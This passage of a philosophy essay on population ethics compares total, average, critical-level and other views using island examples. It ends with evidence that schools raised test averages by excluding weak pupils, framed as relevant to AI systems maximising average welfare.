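| Levelled | 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

In the second outcome, another 100 people live on the far shore. Their lives are worth living and they harm nobody, so it is hard to say it would have been better if they had never existed. This step relies on the mere addition principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* also presents as reasonable.

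Now suppose the climate changes, so that the first group drops from 10 to 8 and the second rises from 4 to 8. The first group loses 200 units in total, while the second, which was worse off, gains 400. Parfit says we could deny that this is an improvement only if we cared most about the people who were already best off. So 200 people at 8 are better than 100 at 10 plus 100 at 4. Since that mixed population was no worse than 100 people at 10 alone, the 200 people at 8 cannot be worse than those 100 either. We can then add 200 people at 2, level everyone to 6, and repeat these steps until we approach a population whose lives contain little more than muzak and potatoes.

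One might object that the newcomers ended up leaving each member of the original group 2 units worse off. Parfit replies that we can judge each pair of outcomes separately. If both groups had always existed and the climate had never changed, most of us would still deny that it would have been better without the people on the far shore.

The argument has a gap, because each population in a chain can be no worse than the one before it while the last is worse than the first. Parfit's second version avoids this by making every step an improvement. Everyone's welfare in a population rises to 105 as a great many other groups come to exist at 45. Next, the best-off group drops from 105 to 104 while an equally large group rises from 45 to 104. Repeating these two kinds of change eventually leaves a vast population with lives barely worth living.

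An averager can refuse to add the extra people, but must then call happy, harmless lives a bad thing. Parfit preferred to question the levelling. He supposed that the world would lose Mozart's music in the first round and Haydn's in the next. Losing one of the best things in life, he suggested, might make an outcome worse even if people gained a lot overall. He also said he would choose a century of ecstasy over an eternity of muzak and potatoes, however much the eternity's small amounts of value added up to. But he could find no sharp break between Mozart and muzak, and he admitted that his answer sometimes seemed to him "crazy".

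### What it costs to make a life worth living

Parfit observed in a footnote that if an extra unit of resources always does most good for the worst off, the total view might seem to favour spreading resources over as many barely good lives as possible. He thought this overlooked the resources needed to bring a life up to the point where it is worth living. Those resources make a good life possible but add nothing to total welfare.

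We can see how much this matters by returning to an island where 1,000 units arrive each year and nobody has to work. Suppose each person needs 5 units just to reach the neutral level, and welfare is the square root of whatever they have beyond that. With N people, total welfare is

N × √(1,000/N − 5) = √(1,000N − 5N²)

The expression under the last root is zero at 0 people and at 200, and highest halfway between. The best population is therefore 100. Each person gets 10 units, half of which cover the overhead. Without the overhead, total welfare would be √(1,000N), which rises with every person added.

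| People | Welfare of each, overhead of 5 | Total | Welfare of each, no overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.87 | 194 | 4.47 | 224 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 224 | 3.16 | 316 |
| 150 | 1.29 | 194 | 2.58 | 387 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 2.24 | 447 |
| 100,000 | Below 0 | Below 0 | 0.10 | 10,000 |

With an overhead of 0.05 units, the best population would be 10,000 people with a welfare of 0.22 each. So the total view recommends something like muzak and potatoes only where making a life worth living takes almost no resources. Human lives take far more, because people need years of food, shelter, care and schooling. The best population size also depends on the shape of the welfare curve. If every unit beyond the first 5 added the same amount of welfare, the total would be 1,000 − 5N, and the best population would be a single very rich person.

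When resources are fixed, total welfare is highest at a particular population size. Commenting on John Q's 2026 essay, MisterMr therefore suggested that people who oppose pro-birth policies might do better to argue that a larger population would lower total welfare than to attack the total view.

Parfit would not have accepted this as a defence of the total view itself. He imagined someone who believes that only the prevention of suffering matters. On that belief, the painless destruction of all life would be the best possible outcome. The fact that nobody can bring it about would be no defence, because the believer ought to regret that fact. Likewise, someone on the island who holds the total view should regret that 5 units of overhead prevent a huge, drab population. Parfit's objection seems right about how the view ranks outcomes, but a planner with 1,000 units to hand out can still follow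 the view without doing anything repugnant.

### Armstrong's few and happy people

The researcher Stuart Armstrong (2013) argued in *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* that one can accept the repugnant conclusion and still use any fixed stock of resources to make a few people extremely happy. One can believe that some enormous drab world is better than a splendid one, yet also believe that the drab world's resources would do more good in a smaller, happier world.

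Armstrong's example scores a population by multiplying its average happiness by the logarithm of its size. If making somebody twice as happy takes four times the resources, the same resources could support 1,000 people at happiness 10 or 250 people at 20. The larger group has twice the total happiness, 10,000 against 5,000, but the smaller group scores higher on Armstrong's formula, about 110 against 69.

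The formula implies the repugnant conclusion, because a logarithm has no upper limit. But to beat ten billion people at a welfare level of 100, a population at level 1 would need more members than a one followed by 1,000 zeros, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. On the total view, just over a trillion members would be enough.

On the earlier island where people work, Armstrong's formula is highest at about 140 people, much nearer to the averager's 100 than to the totaller's 390. If goods arrive without work and there is no overhead, the formula is highest at 7 people, however many units arrive each year. Many people who think the drab world is too large will also think a population of 7 is too small.

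One commenter objected that this doesn't help the total view, since the formula isn't a total. Armstrong agreed that it was neither total nor average, and said he had made it up as an illustration. The formula also keeps one of the average view's worst features, the sadistic conclusion. In the earlier example of ten people at 10, it ranks adding one person at −1 (a score of 21.6) above adding two people at 1 (21.1).

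### Killing one person to make room for another

Armstrong's other reason for rejecting the total view was replacement, which means ending one life and creating another with at least as much welfare. If only total welfare matters, it makes no difference whose welfare it is.

Suppose an island has room for exactly 100 people, and the sea will cover it in forty years. The 100 islanders are all forty years old and have a welfare of 5 units a year, so each has had 200 units and has 200 left. A child born now would have 6 units a year until the sea covers the island, or 240 in total, but there is room for the child only if an islander dies.

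| | She lives | A child replaces her |
|---|---|---|
| People who ever live | 100 | 101 |
| Total welfare | 40,000 | 40,040 |
| Lifetime average | 400.0 | 396.4 |
| Average in each remaining year | 5.00 | 5.01 |

The total view and the momentary average favour the killing, while the lifetime average opposes it. The total rises whenever the value of the newcomer's whole life, w, is greater than the victim's loss, d. The lifetime average rises only when w is greater than m + d, where m is what that average would otherwise have been. Here m + d is 600. In this case, as with the long-lived and short-lived islands, the lifetime average protects people better than the total does.

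One of Armstrong's critics thought he had described the total view unfairly. On this view, a birth does not excuse a killing, because having the child and letting the woman live is better still. With room for 101 people, the total would be 40,240. The two acts conflict only when every place is full. Armstrong replied that, by this logic, a murderer who didn't want children could be allowed one killing in exchange for having a few. The critic answered that such a bargain would make sense only if nobody could stop the murderer more easily and nobody else would have the children, which hardly ever happens.

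Another commenter imagined a case without a killer, in which lightning strikes a woman dead and a slightly happier person emerges from a rock to take her place. He still felt that something bad had happened overall. The critic replied that much of the good in a person's life goes to other people, who now lack a parent, a friend or a colleague. But the commenter had the same intuition about a hermit in the wilderness whom nobody would miss. If we share that intuition, we think a life already under way matters in a way that total welfare doesn't capture.

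In what Armstrong called a more reasonable scenario, resources are fixed, and a totaller should want to kill the least happy people so that happier ones can replace them. A totaller should also want to kill anyone who needs a lot of resources to be happy. If one islander needs 20 units for the welfare that others get from 10, her death makes room for two people as happy as she was. Armstrong thought averagers would disagree about killing her, but that doesn't seem to follow. Someone maximising the momentary average could replace her with one person who needs only 10 units and share the other 10 among everybody.

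The critic answered that people would live in constant fear of replacement, or would have to pretend to be happier than they were, and that a consistent totaller would count these side effects. In the example above, the killing adds only 40 units to the total, so two friends who each lost 1 unit a year for twenty years would cancel the gain. Armstrong replied that a totaller with enough power would want to reshape society so that killing did less of this harm. He conceded that his language had been deliberately emotive, and said he worried about the matter mainly because it might one day be possible to copy minds.

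The living have further protection because a death rarely causes a birth that would not otherwise have happened. If the probability that the woman's death led to the child's birth were less than five in six, killing her would lower the expected total. Most people live in countries with fertility below replacement, and couples don't wait for someone else to die before having a child.

These answers make replacement a poor policy almost everywhere, but whether to kill the hermit still depends on total welfare. Someone who holds the total view can add a side constraint against killing, as someone who holds the average view can, or say that people have a right to their own lives. Armstrong preferred to count killing people who don't want to die against an outcome, heavily enough to rule out repeated killing for small gains, but not so heavily that nothing could outweigh it. With a penalty of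 more than 40 units, the total view would no longer recommend killing the woman on the island, but the best outcome would then not always be the one with the most welfare.

One can defend such a loss on the grounds that the woman already has plans, friends and a wish to go on living, all of which she would lose by dying. If she lives and the child is never born, nobody misses out on being that child. Many people find this argument decisive, but it gives her future years a value beyond the welfare they contain, and the simple total view denies that they have any such value.

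### Replacing everyone on Earth

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes two extreme cases of replacement. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings, and replace them with new beings whose future contains slightly more welfare. In Suboptimal Paradise, the people killed have lives without suffering. A utilitarian who judges acts by total welfare must call both killings right.

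Knutsson was defending negative utilitarianism, the view that our only aim should be to minimise suffering. Its critics say that it would require us to destroy the world, and many of them prefer ordinary utilitarianism. Knutsson thinks those who do can't fairly make this objection. He notes that Dale Jamieson reported in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected the total view because of replacement and the repugnant conclusion, but that writers have hardly mentioned the replacement argument since.

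The usual replies work less well on this scale. If everybody dies at once, painlessly and without warning, nobody is left to grieve or be afraid. The welfare that people now alive have still to come is also only a small part of the total. Suppose 8 billion people each have 200 units of welfare still to come, or 1.6 trillion in all, and humanity's whole future would contain 1,000 trillion. A replacement future that was 0.2% better would add 2 trillion units, more than the 1.6 trillion that people now alive would lose.

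Some utilitarians answer that mass killing would never be the best option in real life. They say the attempt might fail and destroy a good future, and that people who cooperate usually achieve more than people who attack others. Knutsson accepts that some such considerations are strong, but finds that they protect negative utilitarianism about equally well.

Others say that good people should train themselves never to think of killing this way, since those who follow firm rules tend to do more good. Knutsson replies that the killing would still be right by the utilitarian's own standard, whatever habits people ought to have. The best habits also vary from person to person. If vast amounts of welfare were at stake, it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be prepared to carry out the killing.

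A utilitarian could instead accept the result and try to make it sound less terrible. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humanity stepping down in favour of wiser and happier successors, though Knutsson notes that he may mean a gradual and peaceful change. Knutsson thinks killing is easiest to justify when it prevents something worse, as when police shoot an attacker. Creating extra happiness does not seem to him nearly a good enough reason to kill. Most people will agree, including many who would welcome Tännsjö's successors if nobody had to be killed.

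The average view can also favour replacing people with new beings. The lifetime average rises if enough of the new beings live much better lives than everyone before them, and the momentary average rises as soon as the new beings are happier than the people they replace.

### Whether a theory has to avoid the repugnant conclusion

For decades, philosophers treated avoiding the repugnant conclusion as a requirement for a good theory. In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and others signed a short statement against doing so, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agree that a theory may be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that its other features matter and may be decisive. They also agree that the fact that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense.

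The statement does not endorse the repugnant conclusion, the total view or any population policy. Its signatories agree for different reasons, and some reject the reasons others give. Some distrust the intuition because we are bad at grasping huge numbers and at seeing how small amounts add up, may imagine ourselves among the lucky few, and may hear "barely worth living" as "bad". Others think the best theory need not recommend anything repugnant in practice, as in the island example with overhead costs, and that practical cases should count for more than impossible ones. Others doubt that anyone can define a life barely worth living without first settling which added lives make a population better.

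Parfit (2016) replied that although we may be unable to imagine a trillion people, we can understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better than a world of very good ones. That seems correct, because understanding the belief does not require picturing any particular number. His reply leaves open whether the belief is true.

When many people have already lived, the average view behaves much like a sum, and Zuber and colleagues note that it can then also have repugnant implications. Suppose 1,000 people have already lived, with an average welfare of zero. Adding 10 people at 100 raises the average to about 0.99. Adding more than 100,000 people at 1 instead raises it further, so the average view also ranks many barely good lives above a few excellent ones.

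Twenty-nine signatures don't prove anything about ethics, but they weaken a common argument for the average view, which treats the total view's "muzak and potatoes" conclusion as enough to refute it. Late in his career, Parfit said it had been a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible. The same principle also helps defenders of the average view, which has equally unwelcome conclusions.

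### Counting only people who will exist

John Q thinks philosophers go wrong earlier, when they give weight to people who will never live. He meant his example of the family deciding whether to have another child to show this. He used it again in 2026, adding that on Sidgwick's reasoning parents would also have to weigh the many other children they might have. He argues that Rawls's choice from behind a veil of ignorance makes no sense if the chooser might be any of an infinite number of people who are never born. In his view, the practical choice is between letting families decide, which leads to fewer people living better, and raising births through very intrusive policies, which leads to more people living worse. He says Parfit was right to call the latter repugnant.

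The family example is a sensible description of how parents think, but it doesn't distinguish the average view from the total view. Neither view counts the child the smaller family never had. Both add up the welfare of the people who exist in each outcome. The only difference is that the average view then divides this sum by the number of people, and John Q still needs to give a reason for doing that.

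John Q's rule also doesn't rule out killing someone and replacing them with a new person. The child on the sinking island would exist if the planner killed the woman, so the child would count. To protect the woman, John Q would have to keep counting her after her death, as the lifetime average does. His practical choice also assumes that people live better when there are fewer of them, which is uncertain in a world where living standards depend on new ideas.

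### Killing, replacement, births and crowding compared

The comparison below leaves out grief, fear and any separate rule against killing, and assumes that everyone's remaining years would be good. It also assumes that a death does not change who is born, except in the case of replacement. The numbers are for the island where people work.

| | Momentary average | Lifetime average | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
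| Killing someone, with no effect on anybody else | Better if the victim is below average | Worse | Worse |
| Culling equally happy people so that the rest have more | Better above 100 people | Better above 390 people | Better above 390 people |
| Replacing one person with another | Better if the newcomer is happier each year | Better if the newcomer's life is worth more than the average plus what the victim loses | Better if the newcomer's life is worth more than the victim loses |
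| A happy birth that affects nobody else | Better if the child is above the current average | Better if the child's life is above the lifetime average | Always better |
| Best population to reach through births | 100 | 100 | 390 |

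## Compromise principles and the prohibition on killing

On the island where people also work, the best population is 100 for the averager and 390 for the totaller. Most people reject some consequence of each view, so philosophers and economists have looked for principles in between. To apply these principles to the island, suppose its inhabitants are equally well off and are the only people who ever live.

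### Extra people who count for less

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from a common thought, that more people are worth more when there are few people than when there are many. A variable-value view captures this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that rises at first and then levels off:

V = average welfare × f(n)

If f(n) equals n, this is the total view, and if f(n) never changes, it is the average view. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, sets out a version by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in which the first person counts as 1, the next as k, the next as k², and so on, with k between 0 and 1:

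f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

When k is 0.9, f(n) has almost stopped growing by the time the island has 100 people, so the best population is 100. The best population is about 178 when k is 0.99 and about 340 when k is 0.999. We seem to have no ethical grounds for choosing one k over another. Blackorby and colleagues object that we would have to decide which absolute numbers of people count as small and large, and that we could hardly do so without considering how many people the universe can support, which would confuse what is good with what is possible.

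If we count whole lives, a variable-value view has the same implications for killing as the lifetime average. When a happy child's birth affects nobody else, the welfare the child needs for the birth to be an improvement rises with the population. With k at 0.99, the child needs about 5% of the average welfare if 10 people already exist, 42% if 100 do, and nearly all of it if 1,000 do.

The sadistic conclusion therefore returns. Arrhenius takes one person at a welfare of 100 and sets k at 0.9. Adding two people at 1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. Setting k close enough to 1 would make happy births still count as good in a world of billions, but it would defeat the purpose of the view. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) required two leading variable-value views to count some very modest additions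 of good lives as improvements. Given plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well, both views became nearly the same as the total view, with conclusions just as repugnant.

The philosopher Theodore Sider devised a formula under which the birth of a happy person never counts as a loss. It ranks happy people from best off to worst off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. As a result, it favours inequality. Suppose Jim is at 100, Bob is at 20, and each weight is half the previous one. They score 110, but if both were at 65 they would score only 97.5, even though their total welfare would be higher and equally shared. Sider didn't endorse the formula, and offered it only to show that such a formula was possible.

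### A higher bar for new lives

A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount α from the welfare of each life before adding up:

V = (w₁ − α) + (w₂ − α) + … + (wₙ − α)

Blackorby and colleagues defend this view with α above zero, and Broome's distinction between a life worth continuing and a life worth creating suggests a similar view. If α is 0.5 in the island's yearly units, the best population is about 253, and if α is 1, it is about 169. If α is above 1.61, the highest welfare anyone on the island can have, the best population is zero.

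Subtracting α has the same effect as raising the neutral level for births but not for deaths, because the planner subtracts α once per life, however long the life lasts. Suppose α is 40, and a woman who has had 45 units of welfare so far has 30 still to come. Killing her lowers the score by 30, and the 40 is still subtracted. A planner who instead subtracted 0.5 for every year of life would count a year at 0.3 as a loss, and would prefer anyone with such years ahead to die.

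Subtracting α once per life also protects people from replacement. On the sinking island, the total view favoured killing the woman by a margin of 40 units, so a critical level (α) above 40 favours sparing her. The critical-level view also favours long lives over short ones. If α is 10, two lives worth 80 each score 140, while four lives worth 40 each score 120.

Its weakness is that good lives below α count as negative. If α is 20, adding ten people with lives worth 15 counts as −50, while adding one person with a life worth −20 counts as −40, so the planner should prefer to add the person who suffers. Greaves describes a dilemma in choosing α. If α is low, a vast population with lives barely above it can be better than any population with splendid lives, which is close to the repugnant conclusion. A higher α makes that result easier to accept, but then more lives, and better ones, count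 as negative.

Blackorby and colleagues reply that a planner who can reach an outcome with average welfare above α will never choose one below it, so such comparisons won't matter in practice. That may be true, but Parfit rejected this kind of defence of the total view.

They have a better argument from cases in which the dead should be irrelevant. A parent can spend money on a disabled child, giving the two of them lives worth 6 and 5, or have a second child instead, giving the three of them lives worth 6, 0 and 6. Suppose the only other person who ever lived is Euclid. The average is higher with one child if his life was worth 4 (5 against 4), but higher with two if it was worth −10 (1/2 against 1/3). On a critical-level view, one child is better whenever the critical level α is above 1, regardless of how Euclid's life went.

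### Giving the worst off the most weight

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, rank people from the worst off up and give each a smaller weight than the one before, the reverse of Sider's order. Leaving out a further adjustment they allow for inequality, with w₁ as the lowest welfare and β between 0 and 1, the formula is

V = β(w₁ − α) + β²(w₂ − α) + … + βⁿ(wₙ − α)

The weights never add up to more than β/(1 − β), or 99 if β is 0.99, however many people there are, so no number of barely good lives can outweigh a sufficiently good population. With β at 0.99 and α at zero, the best population on the island is about 178, as with Ng's formula. With α at 0.5 it is about 156, well below the 253 under the ordinary critical-level view. Asheim and Zuber also find, in their own model, that discounting by rank leads to a smaller population.

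This view gives potential victims more protection than any total or average view. On the crowded island of 800 people, one death takes 0.21 units a year from the victim and gives the others 0.97 between them, so the total view favours it. But dying early makes the victim the worst-off person who ever lived, so this view gives the loss nearly full weight. It gives the survivors' gains an average weight of only about 0.12, which reduces them to 0.12 units, less than the victim's weighted loss. With these numbers, the view favours killing only when the island has more than about 885 people.

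A birth, however, counts as an improvement among 100 islanders at 1.61 only if the child has at least 1.02, because a new person at the bottom reduces the weight given to everyone else's welfare. Tarsney and Thomas describe a larger world in which 1,400 people have lives worth 100 and β is 0.99. Adding one person at 99.9 makes things worse, and adding any number of people at 1,000 along with that person cannot make up for it. They call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say that it "seems crazy" to them.

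### Counting only what is good or bad for somebody

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Greaves quotes the best-known version, from Narveson (1973), that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". This neutrality is hard to turn into a ranking of outcomes. If adding a child with welfare 5 and adding the same child with welfare 100 would each leave the world exactly as good as before, then the two outcomes must be equally good, which is plainly false.

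One repair is to count only people who will exist whatever the planner chooses:

V = sum of the welfare of everyone who exists in all the options

On an island with 60 people, this principle favours growth to 100, because the original 60 are best off at that size. Killing counts against an option because the victims exist in every option. The case against replacement is even clearer, since the woman on the sinking island loses 200 units of welfare and her replacement's welfare isn't counted. Adding a happy person without affecting anyone else makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

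The rule handles later generations badly because, as Chris Bertram objected to John Q, policies change who is born. Hardly anyone alive a century from now would have existed regardless of the policy chosen. A planner who followed this rule could therefore burn the island's last coal and leave its future people in misery without worsening the score. Greaves adds that the ranking of two options can also change when the planner notices a third option in which some of the people don't exist.

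Another repair adds up harms, where the harm to each person who exists is how far their life falls short of the best life they could have had in any of the options. If a child has a welfare of 100 but could have had 110, that counts as a harm of 10, while having no child counts as no harm. The planner therefore has a reason not to create a very happy person. If two policies lead to entirely different people, one group blissful and the other in agony, the policies tie, because nobody in either group could have been better off.

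Some philosophers conclude that we can't rank populations of different sizes at all. If they are right, there is no best population for the planner to find. But we also couldn't say that adding one person whose arrival ruined everyone else's life would make things worse.

### The person in the middle

Wolff considers replacing the mean with the median, the welfare of the person in the middle when everyone lines up from least to most happy. This needs far less information, because the planner only has to know who is happier than whom, not by how much. On an island of equals, the median is the same as the mean, so the best population is 100.

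As Wolff points out, a planner who counts only the living can raise the median by killing the worst off. Counting whole lives does much to fix this problem for the average but little for the median. If 64 of the 164 islanders die early, they still count in the ranking, but the median person is one of the 100 survivors, whose welfare has risen from 1.49 to 1.61. The planner can sacrifice anyone in the lower half for the slightest gain to the person in the middle.

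The median view is just as crude when applied to births. If five islanders have welfare levels of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, adding a child at 4 lowers the median from 6 to 5, and so does adding a child at −100. Wolff thinks the median view is rightly neglected.

The table compares all these views, counting whole lives and leaving out grief and fear.

| View | Best population | Culling equally happy people | A happy child who affects nobody |
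|---|---|---|---|
| Variable-value, k = 0.99 | 178 | Better above 390 people | Better above a rising share of the average |
| Critical-level, α = 0.5 | 253 | Better above 390 | Better above α |
| Rank-discounted, β = 0.99, α = 0 | 178 | Better above about 885 | Better above a level that rises with numbers |
| Person-affecting | 100 | Better above 390 | Neither better nor worse |
| Median | 100 | Better above 100, if under half die | Never worse if above the median |

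### Why no ranking satisfies everyone

Arrhenius proved that such difficulties are unavoidable for any ranking of populations that depends only on welfare and meets three modest conditions. One condition is that a population is better if the same number of people all have more welfare. Any such ranking must imply the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or an extreme preference for inequality, on which an unequal population can be better than an equal population of the same size that has more welfare.

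Four populations are enough to see how demands of this kind collide.

| Population | Who lives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pinprick | 100 people at 10 and one at −0.01 | 999.99 |
| Crowd | 100 people at 10 and 9,900 at 0.1 | 1,990 |
| Drab | 10,000 people at 1 | 10,000 |
| Small | 100 people at 9 | 900 |

Drab should be better than Crowd, because it has the same number of people, more welfare and perfect equality. Crowd should be at least as good as Pinprick. Otherwise, starting from the same 100 people, it would be better to add a bad life than good ones. Pinprick should be better than Small, because 100 people each gain one unit and the one extra life is only slightly below neutral. It follows that Drab is better than Small, and the same steps work with a million or a billion drab lives.

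Everyone has to give something up. A totaller accepts the result. The average view ranks Pinprick above Crowd. So do Ng's formula and Asheim and Zuber's, with the numbers used above, and any critical-level view with α much above 0.1. Sider's formula ranks Crowd above Drab. One could also deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, or say that it depends on which options are available, as some person-affecting views do. Greaves notes that accepting the repugnant conclusion is a way out of all the known theorems. That supports the total view, but only for people who find its conclusion easier to believe than the alternatives.

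### Past people and animals

The choice between average and critical-level views matters less than it seems, because in a large enough world the two agree. In the theorem by Tarsney and Thomas described earlier, α is the average welfare of the lives beyond our influence. They also work out how many such lives are enough. Suppose option X scores higher than Y on that critical-level view, with scores V(X) and V(Y) and populations n(X) and n(Y). The average view also prefers X once the number of unaffected lives is greater than

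(n(X) × V(Y) − n(Y) × V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y))

In the earlier choice between 100 people at 10 and 200 people at 6, the averager prefers the 100 if there is nobody else in the world. If the island has also had past inhabitants whose lives averaged zero, the critical-level scores are the totals, 1,000 and 1,200, and the formula gives (200 × 1,000 − 100 × 1,200) / 200, or 400. Both options have an average of 2 with exactly 400 such past lives, and the averager prefers the 200 people if there were more. If past lives averaged above 2, the averager would still prefer the 100, however many past lives there were.

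This greatly raises the averager's best population. If past lives had zero welfare, it goes from 100 to about 178 with 100 past lives, about 310 with 1,000, and about 380 with 10,000. As the number of past lives grows, it approaches the totaller's best population of 390.

A planner who counts animals is almost certainly near that limit. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 660 million billion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming 100 billion alive at a time and one in ten dying each year. Giving animals less weight according to their brain size and lifespan reduces this to the equivalent of about 10 trillion lives, still far more than the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived. Most wild animals die young, so average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it is negative, the averager should welcome even some new lives that are slightly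 worse than nothing.

Counting past animals also changes how much an averager would give up to reduce the risk of human extinction. In one of their examples, ten billion people have a welfare of 1 each and face an even chance of a catastrophe that would prevent a vast future population with a welfare of 2 each. If no one else had ever lived, an averager would give up only 0.00000002 units per person to cut the risk by one in 100 million. If 100 billion billion animals had already lived with zero welfare, an averager would give up about 0.2 units per person for the same cut, a fifth of everyone's welfare.

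An averager might refuse to count anyone whose life is already over. Tarsney and Thomas show that planners who do this can end up working against each other. Suppose a first planner must create one person, who will either have a welfare of 0 and die before a second planner takes over, or have −1 and live under the second planner. The second planner will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the earlier person is dead, the second planner picks the one at 6. If the person at −1 is alive, the second planner picks the three at 5, because the larger group raises the average more. The first planner therefore creates the person at −1, since the overall average will be 3.5 instead of 3. Both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

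### Keeping the ranking and forbidding the act

One can forbid killing instead of repairing the ranking. Hurka's *Value and population size* (1983) argues that it is foolish to expect principles about population to be the whole of morality, and that they need side constraints, above all one against killing existing people. Hurka concluded that we should test these principles only in cases where the population grows, since the constraints don't apply there.

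The philosopher Richard Chappell replies in *Killing and Average Utility* that the ranking itself is at fault. If the ranking were right and only the act of killing were wrong, we ought to hope that lightning would strike happy people of below-average welfare, and nobody hopes for that. Their deaths would be bad even if no one caused them. Chappell therefore changes the ranking by averaging over whole lives.

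Chappell seems right about the momentary average. Hurka's proposal to look only at growing populations would hide the problem, since lightning can strike in a growing population too. But Chappell's test doesn't make side constraints unnecessary, because some deaths still raise the score when we count whole lives. If lightning killed 410 of the 800 people on the crowded island, the survivors would gain about three times as much as the victims lost. It isn't absurd to say that this outcome is better in one way, since 390 people who were barely getting by would now live much better. It is still outrageous to suggest that the planner should kill the 410. Similarly, if the islander who needs 10 units a year for her care died, her neighbours could admit that her death had left more for everyone without thinking that anyone had been entitled to kill her.

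It makes sense to apply the lightning test to each ranking first, and add the prohibition on killing only to those that pass. Using the prohibition to correct the momentary average would hide a mistake in that ranking. When added to a ranking of whole lives, the prohibition expresses something that no ranking of outcomes contains, which is that the planner has no right to sacrifice a person's life.

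Even an absolute ban on killing doesn't stop the planner from letting people die, for instance by refusing the sick islander her 10 units, so the islander also needs a claim to care. The ban doesn't help with the theorems either, since nobody kills anyone in Pinprick, Crowd, Drab or Small. Greaves reports that Arrhenius proved similar results about what we ought to choose, without using the idea of a better outcome. People who believe in constraints therefore face the same conflict whenever they decide how many people to create.

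### Whether reproductive freedom rules out birth limits

A planner who may not kill can still limit births, unless a further constraint protects people's freedom to decide how many children to have. In 1968 a United Nations conference in Tehran declared this freedom a basic human right of parents. Garrett Hardin argued against it the same year in his essay on the commons. He reasoned that each couple enjoys the whole benefit of another child while everyone shares the burden, so freedom to breed would ruin everybody, and people should agree to coerce one another.

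Condemning much of what governments have done to enforce birth limits doesn't require appealing to a special right. Forced abortion and forced sterilisation are assaults, so any principle that forbids the state to injure people's bodies also forbids them. Fines, lost benefits and tradable licences like Boulding's are harder cases because they make having a child more expensive without injuring anyone's body.

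The planner's reason for the limit matters here. If a child would have a good life and take nothing from anybody, the birth only lowers the average, and nobody has a complaint that could justify interfering with the parents. Reproductive freedom seems decisive in that case, even for someone who accepts the average view. On a crowded island, other people do have a complaint, because each newcomer leaves them with less. Most freedoms can be restricted when using them harms others enough, and it would be odd if reproductive freedom were an exception. Despite his doubts about adding up happiness, Narveson thought it permissible to restrict population growth to protect the people who already exist.

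Reproductive freedom is probably a weaker constraint than the ban on killing. A planner who refuses to kill can still limit births if disaster is near. A planner who refuses to do either has only persuasion left on an island heading for 990 people. Outside such an emergency, the state should at least have to show that voluntary means have failed before it penalises anyone for having a child. China's government could not have shown this in 1980, when many other countries were lowering their birth rates without compulsion.

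Parents' freedom to choose how many children to have also limits a planner who wants to maximise total welfare. On the total view, an island of 100 people should have 290 more, but parents who want two children would prevent this. If a planner may not forbid a third child to raise average welfare, it is hard to see how a planner could require one to raise total welfare.

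## Institutions and AI systems that maximise a welfare measure

Many real institutions have to raise an average and can also influence who counts towards it. A school that keeps a weak pupil away from a test raises its average through the composition effect, as the imaginary island planner does by killing an unhappy islander, though the school does far less harm. Economists have measured this behaviour in schools and hospitals, and their results matter to anyone who wants an AI system to maximise average welfare.

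### Pupils who miss the test

The economist David Figlio checked whether schools in Florida used suspensions in this way. As Education Week (2006) reported, he studied 41,803 incidents over four years in which one of 504 schools suspended two pupils. In 60% of these incidents, one pupil got a longer suspension than the other. Lower achievers were suspended for 2.35 days on average and higher achievers for 1.91. Worse behaviour by the lower achievers could explain this gap, but it is unlikely to explain why the gap grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades whose results had consequences for the school.

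Florida's education department replied that keeping weak pupils out would no longer help, because since 2002 the state had rewarded schools for improvement. This seems only partly right. Suppose five pupils would score 80, 70, 60, 50 and 20, for an average of 56. Without the last pupil the average is 65, which looks like a nine-point improvement if last year's average was also 56. The school can gain this way only once, because it must leave out a similar pupil next year just to stay at 65. If the state measured each pupil's own progress instead, the school would gain by excluding whoever was likely to progress least.

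The evidence from Texas is better on what happens to excluded pupils later. In the 1990s the state rated its schools mainly on pass rates but ignored the scores of pupils in special education, so schools had a reason to move weak pupils into it. In 1999 Texas began to count those scores. Choi's *Included To Be Excluded* compares schools with many special-education pupils to schools with few, before and after the change, using records that follow pupils into adulthood.

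The reform was meant to make schools pay attention to these pupils, but it left some of them worse off. Schools responded by exempting more of them from the tests, starting with those who had the lowest past scores. When the share of a school's pupils in special education was 10 percentage points higher, the share of those pupils taking the test fell by 7 to 10 points. Average scores in special education rose substantially, but Choi followed individual pupils and found that their scores had not improved. In high schools, the same 10-point difference lowered the graduation rate by 0.7 points and the employment rate between the ages of 25 and 29 by 1.2 points.

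An earlier study by the economists Julie Cullen and Randall Reback used yearly changes in Texas's required pass rate to estimate how much each school stood to gain from exemptions. Schools with more to gain were more likely to increase them, but Choi notes that the effect was moderate and that Cullen and Reback found no similar link with the number of pupils exempted. Choi's evidence is stronger because the 1999 change put pressure on schools through one identifiable group of pupils.

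Some schools did respond to the ratings by teaching better. According to Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, pupils at Texas schools in danger of falling below the minimum standard later went to university more often and earned more at 25. Better schools trying for a higher rating appear mainly to have exempted their low scorers, who later finished college less often and earned less.

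### Surgeons who avoid the sickest patients

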